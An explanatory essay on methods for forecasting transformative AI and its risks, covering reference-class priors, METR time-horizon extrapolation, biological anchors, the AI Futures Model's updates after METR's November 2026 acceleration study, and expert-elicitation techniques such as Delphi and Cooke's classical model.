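The starting date hardly matters in the lower rows. Someone who began with an annual chance of 1/300 never expected quick success, so 70 years of failure lower it only to 1/370. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence against AI arriving soon. A person who gets a very low figure from this model must have expected from the start that the task would take many centuries.

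Davidson's central choice was 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and it drew on four reference classes:

- Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build took a median of 75 years. These were all successes, so Davidson allowed for failures and settled on a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to 1/300.
- Mathematicians have resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year.
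- Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that the annual chance of one more, AGI, should be below 1 in 130.
- Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies. If each had a chance much above 1 in 100 per year, the world would see an implausible number of transformations.

Davidson thought all four arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

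Counting in calendar years also leaves out how fast a field is growing. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial (one attempt that might succeed). One was a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers had done, and the other was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop a single system. Both quantities were growing fast, so more trials would take place before 2036.

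| Definition of a trial | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the three, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. These estimates are now out of date. The lower of the report's two forecasts for the cost of the largest training run in 2036 was $100 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

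Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%. It would fall despite five years of enormous improvement in AI systems because the model updates only on whether AGI exists yet, so a year of great progress counts as a failure just as a year of stagnation does. Davidson acknowledged that this leaves out what many people consider the best evidence, and offered the result as a prior for others to update.

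### Classes for an AI catastrophe

Base rates are harder to use for estimating the danger from AI than for estimating when transformative AI will arrive, because people disagree about what kind of event an AI catastrophe would be.

The estimated chance that AI causes extinction depends on which technologies are in the reference class. People have invented thousands of technologies and survived them all. If the class contains a thousand important inventions, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 1,002 chance, or about 0.1%, of causing extinction. But most inventions could never have killed everyone. If the class includes only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, it has two members, and the same rule gives 25%. The narrower class raises the estimate by a factor of about 250, but the higher figure comes almost entirely from the rule's uniform prior.

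Other people put AI risk among past predictions of doom. Yudkowsky criticises one such argument, in which a commenter dismissed forecasts of superhuman AI by grouping them with all beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which have supposedly come true 0% of the time. That record is a good reason to give little weight to how sincere or numerous the believers are. But it is almost worthless as a base rate for extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. Warnings of smaller disasters have done better, such as epidemiologists' warnings of a global pandemic in the years before 2020.

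The most alarming reference class is species that met a more capable one. Neanderthals and all other human species that lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens* are extinct. North America lost about 70% of its genera of large mammals around the time people arrived, although researchers dispute how much of this was due to the climate. A wider class, all known mammal species since 1500, gives an extinction rate of little more than 1% (about 80 of some 6,000). The comparison also leaves out a large difference, which is that people design and train AI systems, whereas the extinct species had no control over what humans were like.

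The economist Robin Hanson prefers past economic revolutions as the reference class for transformative AI. Farming multiplied the growth rate of the human economy by about 250, and industry multiplied it again by about 60. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson argued that machines able to do most human work could cause another jump of that size, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. Human wages might then fall too low to live on, but people who owned land or businesses would grow very rich. Hanson thought that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people, since wars mostly break out between separate nations and ethnic groups.

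Humanity came through both the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but two cases are a very small sample. People also did the farming and ran the factories, so the new economies depended on their labor. In Hanson's scenario, machines might do all the work, which would remove one reason to expect the pattern to hold.

### Why past survival sets only a weak limit

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) calculated from this that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. But their limit covers only dangers that were present throughout that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes, so it does not apply to the risk added by advanced AI.

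Laplace's rule gives very different estimates depending on the reference class. The chance of extinction in the 74 years to the end of 2100 is 0.04% if we count 200,000 years of survival, but 74/145, or 51%, if we count only the 70 years since AI research began. I wouldn't put much trust in either figure as an estimate of AI risk. The first relies mostly on years without AI, and the second is high because the rule starts with far too high a prior, which 70 years of survival can do little to correct. Even 70 years overstates the relevant record, because the systems people fear did not exist for most of that time.

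Humanity's record of survival is also a biased sample, since nobody can look back on their own species' extinction. If humanity had faced large risks and been lucky, survivors would see the same record as if the risks had been small. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that this bias was unlikely to affect their limits on natural risk much. The bias is harder to rule out for recent dangers with short records.

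Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller disasters. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tried this with more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Deaths per attack followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gave a chance of extinction by terrorism of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the result seriously. The data covered about three orders of magnitude, the extension covered seven more, and a slight bend in the curve could change the answer a thousandfold. A similar calculation for deaths caused by AI would have far fewer cases and would describe only present systems.

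### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and they can have different base rates. The logician John Venn gave an example in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis wants to know whether to go. He could look for figures on Englishmen with tuberculosis, but he also has an age, a trade and a family history, which could narrow the class further. As the class gets narrower, it resembles him more but contains fewer people, until it contains only him.

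Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. An insurer can usually follow that advice. For AI more capable than people, the narrowest class is empty, and wider classes lead to the conflicting estimates above. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this problem when they argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI causing human extinction.

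### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about reference classes for AI since at least 2005. In an email exchange that year, Yudkowsky maintained that an outside view needs cases that are close to repeated draws from the same process, and that there is therefore no outside view of when AI will arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) stood by his earlier suggestion of using predictions of events that the forecaster said were unlike anything before. One could collect such predictions and check how many came true and how long they took.

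Yudkowsky objected that anyone proposing this reference class already has a good idea of what it will show. He argued that one might as well choose predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he describes taking an outside view as finding out what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008 in a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book. Hanson argued from the history of economic growth and predicted that people would make excuses for treating the next revolution as an exception. In a 2010 post, Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". If a single AI system rapidly improves itself and outpaces everyone else, people will say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they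 will compare it to farming. If nothing happens, they will compare it to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel. Nobody can tell beforehand which comparison is right without some theory of how AI will develop, and that theory is an inside view. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes directly, even if this yields only weak and vague predictions.

Hanson replied under the post that he had never tried to end the discussion by appealing to a single reference class. He thought outside and inside views differ in degree. Outside views rely on surface features that have proved useful in many settings, while inside views use longer chains of inference and less familiar concepts. He wanted to know how well others had done when they reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

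Defenders of the outside view answer the charge of reference class tennis with the good argument that inside views are the usual source of overconfidence. In a 1993 paper that Hanson quoted, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones. Hanson added that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. AI researchers have made the same mistake as Kahneman's curriculum team. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

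This reply applies to detailed arguments that AI will be harmless as well as to ones that it will kill everyone. It is a strong reason to distrust one's own certainty, but the experiments behind it compared people's plans with their record on the same kind of task, so they give no reason to think that economic revolutions are a better guide to AI than extinct species are. Yudkowsky therefore has the stronger argument about choosing a reference class, while Hanson is right that an untested causal story deserves less confidence than its author usually feels.

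### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

Part of the dispute is about what "outside view" means. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo came across the claim that people must use the outside view to understand AI rapidly surpassing humanity, because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this exactly backwards, since an outside view would work much better if it had happened many times. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists what people had come to mean by the term. Besides reference class forecasting, they used it for extrapolating trends, deferring to surveys, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his outside-view and inside-view lists.

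Kokotajlo complained that these habits benefit from the good reputation of reference class forecasting but lack the evidence that supports it. He guessed that only about a fifth of the people who said "outside view" were using a reference class at all. He asked people to stop using both terms and name the method instead. Someone who thinks AGI is far off would then have to say whether they have a data set, are deferring to a survey or just find the idea strange.

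One reviewer answered that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and that it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Another reader found the two terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own. His lists are useful either way, because a listener who knows which method a speaker used can ask for evidence that the method works.

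### Who bears the burden of proof

Karnofsky approaches the choice of reference class by asking how good the evidence for transformative AI has to be. He suggests that when people call a claim too wild, they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look improbable. For example, most start-ups don't become the next Google, so a founder who expects that outcome has to explain what is different this time. The comparison supplies a prior, which determines how much evidence the claim needs.

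In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He also gave a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important one. Bayes' rule can express the evidence needed to move from a prior to each estimate as a likelihood ratio. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, based on the count of human centuries, reaching even 15% for the second claim requires evidence with a combined ratio of about 176. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, it requires about 17,600. But moving from Davidson's 20% for AGI by 2100 to two-thirds requires a ratio of only 8.

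Karnofsky responds to the century count by arguing that this century is plainly not typical. The world economy has grown more in the last two hundred years than in all earlier history, and he calculates that it cannot keep growing at the current rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. Other sceptics point out that growth has held at a few percent a year for two centuries and shows no sign of speeding up. Karnofsky accepts this as a reason to doubt that AI will transform the world by 2036. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and one extrapolation of that longer history reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

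Karnofsky disputes the charge that experts have repeatedly predicted that human-level AI was near. The boldest forecasts came between 1956 and 1973, and excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial systems. He discloses that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, produced the analyses he relies on for growth, past forecasts and semi-informative priors. Readers may suspect that a different organisation would have chosen different reference classes.

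Sceptics can also bear the burden of proof. Someone who starts from Davidson's 20% but gives AGI only a 1% chance by 2100 needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely if AGI does not arrive by then as if it does.

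## Extrapolating trends and modelling AI progress

Trend forecasts rely on evidence of how much AI improves from year to year, which Davidson's model leaves out. The forecaster fits a curve to a quantity that researchers have measured for several years, then extends the curve to a level that seems high enough for some milestone.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of AI rely on METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR times professionals on most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve of this form:

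$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(h/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time a human needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $H$ is the time horizon, the value of $h$ at which the probability of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $D$ days, the number of days until it reaches $H$ is

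$$t = D \log_2\frac{H}{H_0}$$

The answer depends heavily on which years one uses to estimate $D$. In a January revision, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole record. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for models since 2023 was about 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. The table starts from the 12 hours that METR lists for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026. Later models make a worse starting point because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

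| Task length (human working time) | Doublings needed | Date if $D$ = 129 | Date if $D$ = 196.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.8 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | November 2029 | November 2031 |

The gap between the two dates grows from eight months to two years because each doubling adds the same difference. The starting value matters about as much. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, or 15 months at the faster rate.

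Errors in the human times mostly affect the horizons, not the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A constant error of that size would move the dates in the table by about five months at the faster rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would distort the trend.

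### What the extrapolation assumes

Extending the trend assumes that whatever drove past growth will keep driving it. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve, which flattens out, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so a good fit to past data cannot rule out a ceiling. Growth can also speed up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

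Extrapolating AI time horizons also assumes that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in horizons since 2023 may come from models crossing this range, but that cannot explain all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly after they passed 30 minutes.

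Other measures have similar problems. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always marks the same difference in temperature. Without such a unit, a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on how someone built the index used to measure it.

Finally, the benchmark has to track the work the forecaster cares about. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's graph as if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR itself warns against this reading. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times lack the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs.

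In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the extrapolations with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would trail the benchmark by five doublings, or about 21 months at the faster rate. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If so, the delay will lengthen, and METR's doubling time is the wrong one to use for predicting when AI will affect real research.

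### Biological anchors

In 2020, before anyone measured time horizons, Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy that used the price of computation to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. The first step was to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Carlsmith had estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and Cotra assumed that an AI system would need roughly ten times as many to run. Cotra then estimated the computation needed for training from six comparisons with biology ("anchors"), each given a weight.

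| Anchor | What the training computation is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, quick feedback | A brain-sized network that learns how it did within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, slow feedback | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
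| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that animal brains have computed since they first evolved | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that none of these would be enough. Growing up takes about $10^9$ seconds, so the lifetime anchor starts from $10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24}$ operations. The evolution anchor is about $10^{41}$, which is $10^{17}$ times higher.

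Cotra then estimated how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of American GDP. At these rates, the computation available to developers, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold about every 2.6 years while spending is rising, and about every four years once spending levels off.

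For each year, Cotra then calculated the probability that the required amount would be affordable. The median date for transformative AI was 2052, and the probability of it arriving by 2100 was nearly 80%.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 essay that the anchors are irrelevant because brains and computers use resources in completely different ways. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year people could first supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the computation needed depends on what researchers know about building AI, which can't be inferred from the computation evolution used. Yudkowsky, who expected AGI sooner than the model predicted, also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in the 1980s to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

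Karnofsky replied that the model is useful for bounding the date, though not for pinpointing it. It estimates when developers could afford to build transformative AI by brute force, with methods much like those of 2020. A better idea could bring the date forward, so the model supports the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century, but not a specific forecast of 2052. This is a reasonable defence, but the bound holds only if large-scale training would work at all, so someone who thinks that present methods lack something essential has no reason to accept it.

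Later data changed the output substantially. In 2022 Cotra brought the median forward to about 2040, partly because AI that automates AI research would be enough to set off a transformation and might be easier to train. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress had been halving the computation needed for a given performance in language models about every eight months. If that figure replaces Cotra's two and a half years, developers gain a factor of ten every 1.4 years instead of every 2.6. The biology had not changed, but Cotra had underestimated the rate of progress in the industry, which researchers could measure directly.

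### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025, along with a model of when AI would match the best human programmers. The model relied partly on METR's time horizon. In many of its simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique, which concentrated on this curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

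$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting length. A model that starts at one hour reaches a one-year horizon in 31 months, and one that starts at one minute reaches it in 37. With ordinary exponential growth, the second model would get there more than two years after the first. titotal objected that a forecast should depend much more on how capable AI is today, that the team had given little justification for the curve, and that the curve fitted the historical data badly. The team had also publicly shown a curve that did not come from the model.

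Lifland accepted and corrected several of the errors but defended the curve's general shape. An AI system that can do everything people can do has no limit on the length of task it can complete, so its horizon is infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but not to choose 10% or to think that the bend has begun.

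At the end of 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which has three main milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI system so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.
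- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model simulates a feedback loop in which researchers, AI systems and computing power for experiments together produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and larger training runs produce more capable AI, which contributes more to research, first by writing code and later through "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Each forecaster enters a range for every uncertain parameter, and the computer simulates many futures. The forecast probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of simulations that reach it by then.

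In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts about a year and a half earlier. It shortened the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

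That cut shows how much of the forecast rested on a guess, and the group soon looked for something better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, noted in August that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that people strongly disagree about how far the trend will bend upwards. The authors now preferred to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

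$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

This gives May 2028. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the threshold matters less than before. The current uplift matters more, and nobody knows it well. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which would give September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would give May 2029.

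The group also tried using AI companies' revenue, and all three approaches gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because progress in coding drives all three measures and the same authors fed them into the same model. The authors still differed, with median dates for the automated coder of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

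### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

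Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so effective labour must rise four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the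 easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. But such reports have a poor record. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that when a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 4 earlier in the year, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true figure at about 1.6. An earlier METR study found that engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

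The AI Futures Project responded within a week with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI from METR's two estimates by taking 80% of a twofold speed-up, measured in doublings ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had assigned less than a 4% probability to an acceleration that large by November.

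The team then kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. This is Bayes' rule with each run as a hypothesis. Runs that match the observation keep their weight, the others drop to zero, and the remaining weights are scaled up to add to 100%. If Kokotajlo's version had produced 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7. Among the matching runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Before the report, Kokotajlo had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029.

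A strict filter treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of runs have an acceleration of about 1.2, 16% have 1.4 and 4% have 1.7, and that the probability that METR would report its estimate is 5%, 25% and 50% respectively. The posterior weights are then 40%, 40% and 20%. Allowing for ordinary measurement error therefore raises the weight on the fast runs from 4% to 20%, whereas a strict filter raises it to 100%.

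### Changing the parameters or distrusting the model

Filtering can only select from the futures that the model can produce. If something outside the model caused the surprise, the runs that remain will match the new number for the wrong reasons.

When an event occurs that a model gave a probability below 4%, that does not refute the model by itself, since a forecaster who makes enough predictions will see some events that unlikely. It counts against the model if a rival model gave the event a much higher probability. If the only rival had given it a 40% chance, the likelihood ratio of 10 would cut an 80% credence in the model to 29%. Some people did expect something like METR's result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised by it and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

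Data that the filter did not use provide another test. When Lifland and colleagues also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later, because the typical run that matched November had sped up more steeply than that. Many of the surviving runs were therefore wrong about May. If the surviving runs had fitted both months, changing the parameters would have been enough. Because they did not, the model's structure is also in doubt, and the date of February 2027 deserves little weight. The team considered changing both the parameters and the structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

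Its simpler methods mostly gave later dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs matching 1.7 in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
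| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods ignore further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late, while inflated reports from staff could make the last date too early. The methods also share much of their evidence, since most depend on data from Anthropic. Considering all the methods together, all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

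Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Others question the acceleration itself. METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

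Another possibility is that much of the rise was a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be a large acceleration, but a forecaster who extends the line should not assume the jump will repeat every year.

The dispute about 2027 depends largely on research taste, which METR's estimate for well-specified tasks does not cover. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents new METR measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did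 worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Developers can train models intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. They have no equally quick way to check whether a new research direction was a good choice, so progress in coding may be a poor guide to when AI can take over choosing research directions.

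## Asking experts and forecasters

Even the most detailed trend model contains numbers that somebody had to guess, such as the time horizon an automated coder would need. Expert elicitation collects such guesses in a structured way. The results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

### Surveys, Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

In a plain survey, each person answers once and alone. A large survey corrects for the habit of listening to the experts most often in the news. But it doesn't correct the answers of respondents who misread a question or lack a fact that a colleague could have supplied, and it gives careful and careless answers equal weight.

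The Delphi method adds feedback. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at RAND in the 1950s, partly because people in meetings defer to whoever is most senior or talks most. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. In an early study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The narrower range does not show that the last answers were better, since people may move towards the group because they dislike standing apart rather than because its reasons are good.

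In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts discuss a question but do not have to agree. Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed it in Australia, where they worked on problems such as biosecurity. Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest and a highest plausible value before a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to set their range too close to it. The group then compares anonymous answers and discusses what the question means and what evidence each person has. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers average the second estimates.

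Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, dealt with the problem of unequal experts in what he called the classical model. Experts give a range for each quantity, usually a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Some of the quantities are test questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. With $N$ test questions, $s_i$ for the share of true answers that fell in band $i$ and $p_i$ for the share that should have, the calibration score is

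$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, $C$ is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The analyst multiplies it by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and the product sets the expert's weight. The table shows three invented experts with equally narrow ranges and twenty test questions.

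| True answers in the four bands | Calibration score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The last expert's 90% ranges missed the true value half the time, so the model gives that person almost no weight. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) checked 33 studies by calculating the weights from four-fifths of the test questions and testing them on the rest. On a measure that combines calibration with narrowness, the weighted answers beat a simple average in 26 studies. They did better because their ranges were narrower, as the simple average was slightly better calibrated.

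### Why AI has few good test questions

A test question is useful only if it draws on the same knowledge as the real question. Volcanologists who advise on an eruption can answer test questions about earlier eruptions, but there are no earlier arrivals of transformative AI to ask experts about.

Analysts can test experts on near-term questions, such as how long METR's time horizon will be at the end of the year. An expert who gets these right knows how fast benchmarks are moving. Judging the risk of people losing control of AI in 2070 is a separate skill, and no one has data on how closely the two are correlated.

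The answers to near-term questions also tend to be correlated, as state results in an American election are. Cooke's formula assumes the questions are independent, so it would give nearly all the weight to whoever happened to guess the pace of AI correctly that year.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known elicitation on AI is a plain survey by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts has run it four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It released the 2024 results about two years later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

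The 2023 wave is still the largest. Grace, Stewart and colleagues first described it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, and 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were almost identical to those of earlier waves, which makes changes over time easier to see.

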